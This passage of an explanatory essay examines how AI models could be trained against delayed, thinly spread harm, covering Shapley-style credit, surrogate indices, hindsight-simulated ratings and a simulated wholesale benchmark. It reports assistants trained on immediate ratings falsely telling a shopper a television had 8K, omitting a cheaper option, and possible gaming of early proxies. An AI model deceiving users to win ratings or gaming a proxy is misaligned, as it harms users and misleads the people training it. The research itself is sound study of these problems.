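| Difference reward | The outcome without this reply | 1,000 days | 0 |
| Shapley value | The outcome for many combinations of replies | 10 days | 1 day |
| Degree of responsibility | The fewest changes that would make this reply decisive | 1,000 days | 1.1 days |
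| Probability of causation | The risk with and without this reply, free of confounding | 1,000 days | 0 |

If each careless reply instead caused one day of illness regardless of the others, the difference reward and the Shapley value would both be one day. Much of the harm from needless antibiotics is probably closer to this, since each course makes it a little easier for resistant bacteria to spread. The choice of rule matters most when harm occurs only past a threshold, or when other causes would have produced it anyway.

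### When one model wrote all the replies

Difference rewards treat the 1,000 replies as if 1,000 separate agents had written them, but a single model may have written them all. Replacing that model with a careful one would prevent the outbreak, so comparing the two models would show the full 1,000 days.

Training usually moves in small steps, though. Suppose the model handles 10,000 conversations about coughs and is careless in 10% of them. Reducing that rate to 9.9% cuts the number of careless replies from about 1,000 to about 990, and the same outbreak still happens. The harm hardly changes until the rate gets close to 1%, so a method that relies on small improvements has little to learn from.

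A Shapley penalty would train the model to give fewer careless replies. The penalty would start at one day per careless reply, then rise to two days when 500 were left and ten when 100 were left. Below 100 it would vanish, and if users liked the careless replies, their ratings could push the number up again. The model might settle close to the threshold, which is risky if the developer has estimated the threshold wrongly.

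The Shapley penalty can also take away whatever users liked about the careless replies without preventing any harm to others. If this model wrote only 200 of the 1,000 careless replies and competitors' models wrote the rest, eliminating its 200 would leave 800, and the same outbreak would happen. The penalty makes more sense if all the developers apply it.

### The harmless torturers

Philosophers have long argued about whether an action can be wrong if it makes no noticeable difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined 1,000 torturers who each used to inflict severe pain on one victim by turning a dial 1,000 times. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns each of the 1,000 victims' dials once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

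Parfit thought the torturers were still acting wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. When more people contribute than the harm requires, he held responsible the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the outbreak, that group is 901 careless replies, the same number that appears in Chockler and Halpern's fraction. Many different groups of 901 can be drawn from the 1,000 replies, so this doesn't identify particular culprits.

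Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) defends judging acts one at a time by their expected consequences. If a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time 25 are sold, a customer who buys one chicken has a one-in-25 chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect is one more chicken ordered. Kagan argues that apparently imperceptible harms must also have triggers somewhere.

Kagan's reasoning can give the same answer as the Shapley value for the outbreak. If the number of other careless replies is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999, a reply has a one-in-1,000 chance of being the hundredth, so its expected harm is one day. The answers match because the Shapley value averages over every order in which the replies could arrive, which makes every number of earlier replies equally likely.

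Mark Budolfson objected in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that people often have good reason to think they are far from a trigger. Waste and spare stock in a supply chain can absorb one customer's purchase, so its expected effect may be far smaller than the average effect. Similarly, if a developer knows that other systems produce 800 to 1,200 careless replies every winter, there is almost no chance that one more will be the hundredth. Difference rewards and the probability of causation for a single reply are therefore also near zero in this case, while the Shapley value still assigns it about one day.

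Julia Nefsky, replying to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), questioned whether there has to be a trigger. Perhaps no single turn of the dial makes the pain worse, just as no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still help bring about a result if the result might fail to happen partly because there are too few such acts.

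None of the four formulas captures Nefsky's view. If every step changed the harm by zero, the Shapley values would add up to zero, although the victims are in agony. This is less of a problem for countable harms, such as days of illness, than for loneliness or loss of trust.

 

### Credit in teams of language models

Researchers already use counterfactual credit to train language-model agents, but mostly in small teams of agents on tasks that can be checked quickly. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes C3, a method that applies branching to a team by replacing one message in a finished run with alternatives and letting the other agents continue to the end. As with any branching, the trainer has to restore everything that affects what follows.

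They tested C3 on a pair of agents solving maths problems, one planning and the other writing the solution. With four continuations per alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the values. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the ceiling for this comparison.

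Rankings of the opening message were less reliable in longer chains. The researchers split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternatives for that message in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, though the decline wasn't steady, since a three-agent chain scored 0.16 and a four-turn workflow 0.46. The ten-agent correlation was so low mainly because the first message made little difference to the answer, which left almost nothing to rank. The researchers trained only the two-agent team, which scored 82.8% on a set of maths problems, compared with 74.5% using the strongest rival method.

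Other methods delete an agent's contribution altogether. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did this with a pair of agents and reported gains that varied across models and datasets. The C3 paper objects that deletion measures the value of having the agent there at all rather than of what it said.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its method, SHARP, as Shapley-based and gives the full formula. In practice, SHARP removes one worker at a time and compares the scores, which amounts to a difference reward. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, against 30.81 for the best competing method. After training, about 13% of the workers had positive credit and about 4% had negative credit. Some of the rest may have contributed nothing, but others may have found the same fact as another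 worker, and removing one worker at a time can't distinguish these cases.

Calculating exact Shapley values soon takes too much computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every action. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for simulated events such as market crashes in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*. Four agents acting over five steps take 20 actions, which gives more than a million combinations. A thousand random samples usually came very close to the exact answer. They replaced each removed action with one that experts had labelled safe, so the scores depend partly on the experts' choices.

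*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the largest calculation, covering 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. It uses a relative of the Shapley value that scales up everyone's activity from zero together, which avoids rerunning anything. For one topic, the 90% of users with the fewest followers accounted for 76% of a measure of the attention it received. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, that group's share fell to 52%, so a small sample can badly understate what many minor contributors do together. But the calculation divides up a formula that the researchers wrote, and they say it doesn't establish counterfactual causation. They also didn't use it to train anything.

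### Harm compared with what?

Each of these rules requires choosing a default to put in place of the action, as do formal definitions of harm. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, and count only the losses. Their system maximises expected benefit minus a penalty for expected harm.

Two treatments can have the same survival rate but harm different numbers of patients. For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. Compared with no treatment, the second therefore harms 10% of patients, and the first harms none. Survival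 rates alone don't reveal this difference because harm depends on what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to relying on a simple comparison with a default action. Suppose an assistant persuades a user to get antibiotics that a doctor would otherwise have prescribed an hour later. Under the simple comparison, the advice did no harm, even though it led the user to get the drug. Their definition of harm uses a theory of causation under which the advice can still be a cause. It also replaces the default action with a default level of welfare, and the test is whether the person ended up below that level.

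That level often comes from social norms about what people can expect. In the grid simulation, an assistant that leaves the bystander trapped in a corner may do harm if the default is being free to move, but not if the default is being trapped. *Quantifying Harm* (2023), by the same three researchers, adds that summing everyone's expected harm can give counterintuitive answers. The sum is about the same whether a million people each lose a minute and a half or one person is ill for 1,000 days.

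Changing the baseline can even reverse a training update. In the original cough example, antibiotics earned 0.9 from the user and did 0.4 of harm to strangers, while advice to wait earned 0.6. If the baseline is advice to wait, waiting scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5, as before. If the baseline is ordinary care that does 0.2 of harm, antibiotics are penalized only for the extra 0.2 and score higher, 0.7 to 0.6.

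A developer could avoid the reversal by also rewarding replies that do less harm than the baseline. Waiting would then gain 0.2 and win 0.8 to 0.7, the same margin as before. The baseline would no longer affect which reply wins, but the score would stop distinguishing harming strangers from failing to make them better off.

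## Early proxies and simulated outcomes

However a developer divides up the harm, no one can count the resistant infections until they happen. Medical researchers often can't wait that long either. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, because finding out how long the patients live would take years. Tumour size is then a *surrogate*, an early measurement used to predict a late outcome.

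*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates into a single prediction, using two datasets. The first comes from a recent experiment and includes who received the treatment and some early measurements, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. The second consists of older records that include the same early measurements and the late outcome, but not who received the treatment.

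Researchers start with the older records. They estimate the average late outcome $Y$ for people with early measurements $s$ and background characteristics $x$, such as age. This prediction is the *surrogate index*:

$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\, X=x]$$

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and treat it as the outcome. If a coin toss decided who received the treatment, the estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' averages:

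$$\hat\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid W=0]$$

Here $W$ is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for everyone else.

One example in the paper is a policy of smaller school classes. Suppose in the older records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading goes with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on the chance of finishing school is $5 \times 0.4 + 2 \times 0.6$, or 3.2 percentage points.

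Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from its early results and the records of three other sites. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and public aid, they came close to the real long-term effect on employment. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those of the estimate made directly from nine years of results.

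The errors shrink because the index leaves out whatever happens to people later for unrelated reasons. This could help a great deal with thinly spread harm. An obvious early measurement for the cough assistant is whether the user fills an antibiotic prescription within a week. If careless replies raise the share of users who do so from 30% to 32%, an experiment needs about 8,400 users per group to detect the change, by the rule of 16. That is far fewer than it would need to detect the effect on strangers directly.

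The experiment would then measure only how replies affect prescriptions. The effect of prescriptions on resistant infections would still have to be estimated from older records, which are open to all the confounding described earlier.

### What the early measurements must capture

The method depends on two assumptions besides a sound experiment. One is *surrogacy*, which means that the early measurements capture the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice set out this condition in 1989. Among people with the same early measurements and background, knowing who received the treatment should not help researchers predict the late outcome. The cough assistant would violate this condition if it also persuaded users to keep leftover pills for next winter, since the prescription records would not show that harm.

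*Comparability* means that the old relation between early measurements and late outcomes still holds. If bacteria have become more resistant since the older records ended, each unnecessary course of antibiotics may do more harm than the index predicts.

Athey and colleagues show that researchers cannot test the assumptions with the data, because neither data set contains both the treatment and the late outcome. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that strong correlation is not enough to make the early score a reliable substitute for the late outcome. Suppose the late outcome equals the early score for untreated people and the early score minus 5 for treated people. The correlation is perfect within each group, but a treatment that raises the early score by 2 lowers the late outcome by 3.

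Using several early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If its older records come from informative advertisements, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predict purchases. If the company later runs clickbait, people click without buying, and the prediction is too high. Adding the time people spend on the website would reduce this error, because visitors who came for the clickbait soon leave.

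Using the index as a reward makes the problem worse. An experiment tests one treatment chosen for other reasons, whereas training searches through many replies for those that score well. Some will score well because they change the early measurement without changing the outcome. An assistant penalised for prescriptions filled within a week might learn to recommend a prescription that the user can fill on the eighth day. The older records would show no sign of this problem before training began to exploit them.

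### Fewer prescriptions, more infections

A surrogate can even mislead about the direction of an effect. A treatment can improve an early measurement that is positively associated with the outcome, yet make the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) calls this the *surrogate paradox*. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) stresses that it can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

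An example with invented figures for the cough assistant shows how this can happen. Most of its users live in ordinary households, where 100 courses of antibiotics lead to one resistant infection in somebody else. A few live in care homes, where infections spread more easily and 100 courses lead to 20 such infections. A new version of the assistant discourages antibiotics for most users but recommends them more often to care-home residents, who tend to describe more symptoms.

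| | Households | Care homes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: courses | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Old version: infections in others | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| New version: courses | 200 | 70 | 270 |
| New version: infections in others | 2 | 14 | 16 |

The older records show 13 infections for 350 courses, or about 0.037 per course. The new version leads to 80 fewer courses, so the index predicts about three fewer infections, but three more occur. A reward based on the index would favour the new version.

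Recording where each user lives would fix this, because the index could then treat the two groups separately. This isn't possible if the records omit the difference that matters. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes a similar case at a streaming service. A new feature could greatly increase viewing among subscribers who would have stayed anyway, and slightly reduce it among those already likely to cancel. Total viewing and cancellations would both rise.

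The paradox has done real damage in medicine. *Surrogacy marker paradox measures in meta-analytic settings* refers to cases that shortened thousands of lives.

### Tests against real long-term results

Online companies have the most experience with early proxies, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about results months later. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed 200 Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 variants of the company's personalisation algorithms. The index used data from each member's first 14 days to predict the average over 63 days.

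The index reached the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time. About 79% of the variants had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, so always answering "no effect" would have matched the full result that often, which makes the 95% less impressive than it sounds. The index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of the variants. If both shares are right, the two methods could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly wrong.

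The launch decisions are more informative. If Netflix had based its decisions on the index, 79% of the variants it launched would also have been launched on the 63-day results. It would have launched 65% of the variants that the 63-day results supported launching, and none that those results showed to be significantly worse than the existing version. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed launches by running about 53% more experiments, which is easily feasible when each test lasts only two weeks.

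The prediction was fairly easy, though, because the index used early values of a measurement to predict the 63-day average of the same measurement. The first 14 days made up 22% of that average.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. They also thought an elaborate index rarely does much better than the early value of the outcome itself.

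Short-term effects do sometimes reverse when companies change prices, push players to spend more in games, or alter how they rank content by quality. In one Facebook experiment, randomly chosen users got a feed with fewer of the quality checks that demoted clickbait and similar material. They were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower than in the comparison group after three weeks but higher after three months.

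An assistant's replies are probably closer to these cases than to a routine website change. Flattery, like clickbait, appeals to people at once, but they may regret it later. The workshop evidence is also weaker for harmful changes than for good ones, because companies tend to stop an experiment early when the change is obviously bad.

Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes is closer to training than judging a single change is. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) did this with digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. In the first experiment, some subscribers got eight weeks at $4.99 instead of $6.93. The researchers used six months of reading and payments to predict each subscriber's long-term revenue, then used the predictions to learn who should get a discount. The resulting rule did about as well as one learned from the actual long-term revenue.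 Yang and colleagues say the data rule out a large loss from using predictions, although Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power.

The index has been less accurate outside the technology industry. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever version of the method they used. They suspect the early measurements missed part of the effect, and suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound on a benefit.

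If the index shrinks harmful effects in the same way, it will make them look milder. An error of that size could also hide a thinly spread harm. In these trials, the index's standard errors were on average about half of those from the real long-term outcomes, so its estimates can be more precise but less accurate.

### Causes that the records leave out

Hidden causes are a particular problem for an index built from ordinary records. People with more free time watch more television this week and are also more likely to keep their subscription. An index that ignores free time will overstate how much early viewing affects retention. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, in which several methods based on ordinary records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, some with the wrong sign.

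*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses two indirect signs of a hidden cause to try to correct for it. In job training, the hidden cause might be ability or motivation, which affects both early employment and later earnings. One sign could be a test score from before the training, which reflects ability and can't be changed by the training. The other could be a later survey of people's confidence in looking for work, which reflects motivation but has no effect of its own on earnings among people with the same early employment. If the survey still predicts earnings among those people, the hidden cause must be responsible, and the association helps to show how large its influence is.

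On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, this method came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. It requires that the two signs behave as assumed. It also can't detect an effect that bypasses the early measurements, because nobody in either data set has both a known treatment and a known late outcome.

Past experiments offer another way to deal with hidden causes. Each one assigned people to groups at random, so any change it caused in early viewing was unrelated to how much free time they had. Bibaut and colleagues therefore use past experiments as instrumental variables, just as the German petrol study used the brand-wide adoption of pricing software. If the experiments that raised early viewing also tended to raise retention, early viewing probably has its own effect on retention.

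Sigerson and colleagues use simulated experiments to show how comparing experiments can mislead. Even if the treatments do nothing, some treatment groups will by chance contain more keen viewers than their control groups, and will score higher on both early viewing and retention. Plotting one difference against the other then shows a strong relationship. Researchers can remove this false relationship by randomly splitting each experiment's participants in half and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so the same chance imbalance can't raise both.

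In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) predict the effects of whole experiments instead of individual outcomes. They look for past experiments whose effects developed similarly over the first 20 days, and use those to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55. Using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they find evidence against both surrogacy and comparability. For instance, treatments often continue and keep affecting people after the early measurements end. A change to an assistant also continues after its first test, so a continuing treatment seems a more suitable model for it than a treatment that happens once.

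All of these tests predicted outcomes for a company's own customers or a programme's own participants. An archive of past experiments contains only what the company measured at the time, and a streaming service has no reason to record outcomes for its viewers' neighbours.

For the cough assistant, the older records would have to link prescriptions to resistant infections in other people. Such records exist for whole towns or regions, but they don't show whose antibiotics led to which infection. Athey and colleagues mention that further assumptions are needed when one data set covers individuals and the other covers postcodes. Here, we would have to assume that an extra course of antibiotics does about the same harm whoever takes it, which was false in the care-home example.

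For a harm that nobody had yet connected with assistants, a developer wouldn't even know which early measurement to collect.

### Rating the advice after the result

Where no older records exist, a developer could simulate the outcome. In ordinary RLHF, raters judge a conversation straight after it ends, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters see a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation.

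A user talks to the assistant and acts on its advice, for example by buying a television. A *world model*, which predicts what happens next, then simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed. The user gives a rating only after seeing this result. In the training runs, Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, simulated both the user and the world. It compared conversations with two rival shops and picked the one that had given better service. Training used 10,000 such comparisons for each setting.

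The settings were an online shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each task offered three options with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the features, but the user had to ask about them. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models that are well behind current systems.

Liang and colleagues measured how well the user actually did with a score they call true utility:

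$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the purchase lacks the required feature} \\ p_{\min}/p_{\text{paid}} & \text{if it has the required feature} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price of any option with the feature, and $p_{\text{paid}}$ is what the user paid. In one task the user needed a television with 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored 0.77. A third cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give a resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said the third one had 8K, and the user bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

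As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B in the online shop, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| How the ratings were given | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

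Buying nothing scores zero, so customers of the first assistant would have done better to ignore it, although they were almost perfectly satisfied.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who were told to shop for an item with a particular feature. The participants rated the service, found out whether their purchase had the feature, rated the service again and decided whether to keep the item.

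| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to choose the better assistant. The purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so it measured how people react to learning a result rather than how they would feel after a year with the wrong television.

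### Why a rough simulation can still help

The simulations don't have to be very accurate, and the reason is the most useful idea in the paper. Leaving out some of the notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $s$ is the true state of affairs, such as which televisions have 8K. In an immediate rating, the average runs over $b$, the user's beliefs after the conversation. The assistant can raise that average by making the user believe something false. In a hindsight rating, it runs over $P$, the world model's beliefs, and the developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The world model may be wrong about televisions, but the assistant can't make it more wrong by lying to the customer.

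The results with the assistant's own model as the simulator support this. Its simulations were less accurate than those of a model ten times the size, but they produced nearly as much true utility.

The protection covers lies to the rater but not consistent errors in the simulator. The assistant still influences what the user does, as it should, so training will favour advice that leads to outcomes the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly showed antibiotics curing viral coughs, the assistant would learn to recommend them without deceiving anybody.

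Ratings can also go wrong because of what the rater doesn't see. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them and didn't mention a suitable one at $770. The customer bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks. The simulation showed the result of the purchase but nothing about the other dishwashers, so the rater couldn't penalize the omission.

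### Adding strangers to the simulation

Liang and colleagues define utility by the user's own preferences and simulate only what happens to the user, so their simulations leave out harm to strangers.

In the cough example, hindsight might even make antibiotics look like better advice. The simulated user takes them, recovers within a week and rates the advice highly. The user would have recovered anyway, but one simulated future doesn't show that. If the rater also sees a conversation in which the user waited and recovered, the outcomes are equal. The rater then chooses the conversation that felt better, which is still the reassuring one that recommended antibiotics.

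A developer would have to deliberately include other people in the simulation, much as the researchers in the grid experiment added the bystander to the score. The computer could calculate the effects on the bystander exactly in that experiment because the grid had 25 squares and known rules.

Thinly spread harm is also hard to capture in simulations that show one future at a time. If one careless reply in 10,000 leads to a resistant infection in somebody else, a training set the size of Liang and colleagues' would contain about two such infections even if every reply were careless, and almost every rater would see a future in which nothing went wrong.

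It would be better to show the outcome of giving the same reply to everyone with the same cough, which is roughly what a widely used model does. Over a million conversations, the same risk comes to 100 infections. The developer could show the rater that figure or subtract a penalty for it from the reward. A user might still rate the reply highly after seeing the figure, so the penalty seems safer, provided that someone with the authority to set its size does so.

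Even a perfect simulation could give almost no weight to a harm five years away. Liang and colleagues prove that ratings approach the ideal as the simulation runs further into the future, but their ideal uses a discount factor below 1, which gives later outcomes less weight.

Most importantly, the figure of one in 10,000 needs a source. Models trained to forecast real events may eventually make better simulators, but a simulation can only include a harm if something in its data or rules produces it.

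Neither method would have detected the harm from DES. In 1950, a simulation based on everything doctors knew about the drug would have ended with the birth of a healthy girl. There would have been no older records for fitting a surrogate index, because the oldest exposed daughters were still children.

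## Delayed outcomes that have been used in training

In a few projects, researchers have trained models on the delayed outcome itself, rather than on a surrogate or simulation of it. These projects concern forecasting, a simulated wholesale business and podcast recommendations. None of the projects was designed to reduce harm to third parties, but comparing them helps explain why the antibiotic example is so much harder.

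### Forecasts that events settle

A forecast is the simplest case. A model estimates today how likely something is, events settle the question later, and a program compares the two. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used this method at a company called Lightning Rod Labs. They froze a collection of news articles at a chosen date, generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen afterwards, and let the model read only the earlier articles. A second language model, which could read later news but never saw the forecasts, worked out what had happened. The reward was

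$$R = y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This rule punishes confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 50% scores −0.7 and a forecast of 99% scores −4.6.

The model made four forecasts for each question, and training compared them using GRPO. If the forecasts were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and the event happened, their scores would average −0.81. The 80% forecast would get an advantage of +0.59 and the 20% forecast −0.79, so training would favour the reasoning that led to the 80% forecast.

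Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions whose outcomes came between a few days and several weeks after the forecast date. They tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and the *calibration error* measures how far the stated probabilities were from how often the events happened. Lower is better for both.

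| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, without this training | 0.211 | 0.19 |

Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the model started barely better than that. Its score also improved, from 0.243 to 0.198, on 500 questions generated the same way as the training set.

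Every event had already happened when training began, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the outcomes. They hid the later news from the model, and they chose events that came after its original training data ended so that the answers wouldn't be in that data.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, on outcomes that took only a day to arrive. At eight each evening, their system gave the models 500 questions that would be settled the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas would peak at 84–85°F. A model had to search the web at least once before it answered. The system stored the model's searches and forecast, looked up the result at half past eight the following evening, filled in the reward and updated the model. By then the model had changed by at most about a day's training, so the stored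 attempt was still close to what the current model would do.

After eight days of this training, all three models were generally more accurate and better calibrated on a common set of 500 questions. Part of the improvement may have come from copying the odds on betting sites such as Polymarket, which the models could look up. Han and colleagues leave open how large that effect was.

Even with a one-day delay, an average of 36% of the questions had no usable answer at the appointed time over five days of monitoring, because some sources published late and some events didn't take place. The system discarded those questions, even if the answer might have appeared a day later. At that rate, about 2,600 of the 4,000 questions from eight days of training would have produced a reward. The loss may not matter much for questions about the weather in Dallas, but a developer who applied the same rule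 to harm would repeatedly discard the harms that take longest to appear.

Forecasting also avoids a problem with most other delayed feedback, where the outcome shows only what followed the action taken. If a model suggests antibiotics, for example, the outcome doesn't show what would have happened if it had advised waiting. But the temperature in Dallas doesn't depend on what a model predicts, so a single outcome can score every possible forecast, including those nobody made.

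### A wholesaler that slowly loses its customers

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes *SMB Bench*, a simulated business in which the agent's own decisions cause the delayed harm. The paper is a preprint by Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes from their company, Oro AI.

The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each morning starts a new conversation, in which the agent can search the business records and read the notes it left itself. In some versions, a customer that receives less than it ordered orders less in the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries 10% short, its orders have fallen by two-thirds. The agent can prevent this by switching on automatic emergency purchases, which cover the shortfall at about two and a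 half times the wholesale price.

Bansal and colleagues tested 16 recent models in 859 simulated quarters. Only three earned more on average than a fixed rule, which used the last 14 days of sales to estimate demand and ordered enough to cover it plus a small buffer. The rule made $6,412 a quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, and the worst lost $8,667. A program that followed experienced wholesalers' practices, including protecting every customer from the first day, made $10,795.

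The researchers then examined nine of the models in 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. In 12 (3.7%), it also protected all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 wrote down the cause in 26 quarters but never protected all six customers that quickly. In one quarter it decided, based on eight days of history, to leave the protection off until it saw evidence of lost demand. Its unprotected customers ended up ordering 11% to 20% of their normal volume, and its notes on the final day still listed their sensitivity as unverified.

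The 3.7% figure somewhat understates the models' performance, because a model that protected its customers early had less left to discover. By Day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had reached full protection and GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5% of the products its customers ordered. Both models may have been acting out of ordinary caution rather than responding to lost orders.

Some later changes would have happened even if customers hadn't reacted. Models made a large change to their protection in 11% of the quarters in which customers didn't react, compared with 20% of those in which they did.

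The clearest example of learning came from a run in which Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on Day 2 and left four exposed, which gave it a comparison group. When it compared the two groups on Day 10, the exposed customers' orders had roughly halved, while the protected customers were still ordering as much as before. It protected the other four that morning.

The models often didn't act on what they had written. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a forecast of demand for a product, it then stocked less than 60% of that forecast. The researchers replayed some of the weeks in which GPT-6 Astra and a related model had written that they should restock but mostly hadn't. Placing the recommended orders raised the quarter's result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

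### Training from a saved morning

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train smaller open models to do better. Their first attempt used an early proxy, a score for how well the model restocked onions on a single morning. The score went up but profit over the 90 days went down. Products share delivery trucks and cash, so an order that restocks onions well can still hurt the business as a whole. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that researchers commonly respond to uninformative final scores by adding scores for individual steps, which can cause the same problem if they are chosen badly.

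Imitation also failed. The researchers trained a model to copy the actions in the 44 most profitable runs by stronger models. In 17 of 24 trials it stopped early because of errors, and it never beat the stored run it started from.

The method they settled on starts from a saved morning. The program takes a stored run by a stronger model, picks a morning between Day 60 and Day 85, and replays everything up to that point. The model in training then plays four separate continuations to the end of the quarter, with the same random events in each. A continuation gets a reward of 1 if it finishes properly and earns more than the stored run did, and 0 otherwise. If $\bar R$ is the average of the four rewards, the advantage of continuation $i$ is approximately

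$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}$$

If one of the four succeeds, it gets +3 and each of the others gets −1. As with GRPO, the model learns nothing when all four get the same reward.

Rewarding profit in dollars had worked less well than the simpler reward, which counts a crash the same as any other failure. With the dollar reward, a run that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000. This lowered the average so much that the other three continuations got large positive advantages even when they were poor.

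The simulator also counts harm that comes after the episode ends. When the quarter closes, it deducts an estimate of the orders that disappointed customers won't place over the next 28 days. Without this charge, an agent could save money in the last few weeks by letting customers down, because the lost orders would come too late to affect its score. The designers could calculate the charge because they had written the rule for how customers react, but nobody has an equivalent rule for how one reply about a cough affects infections in 2031.

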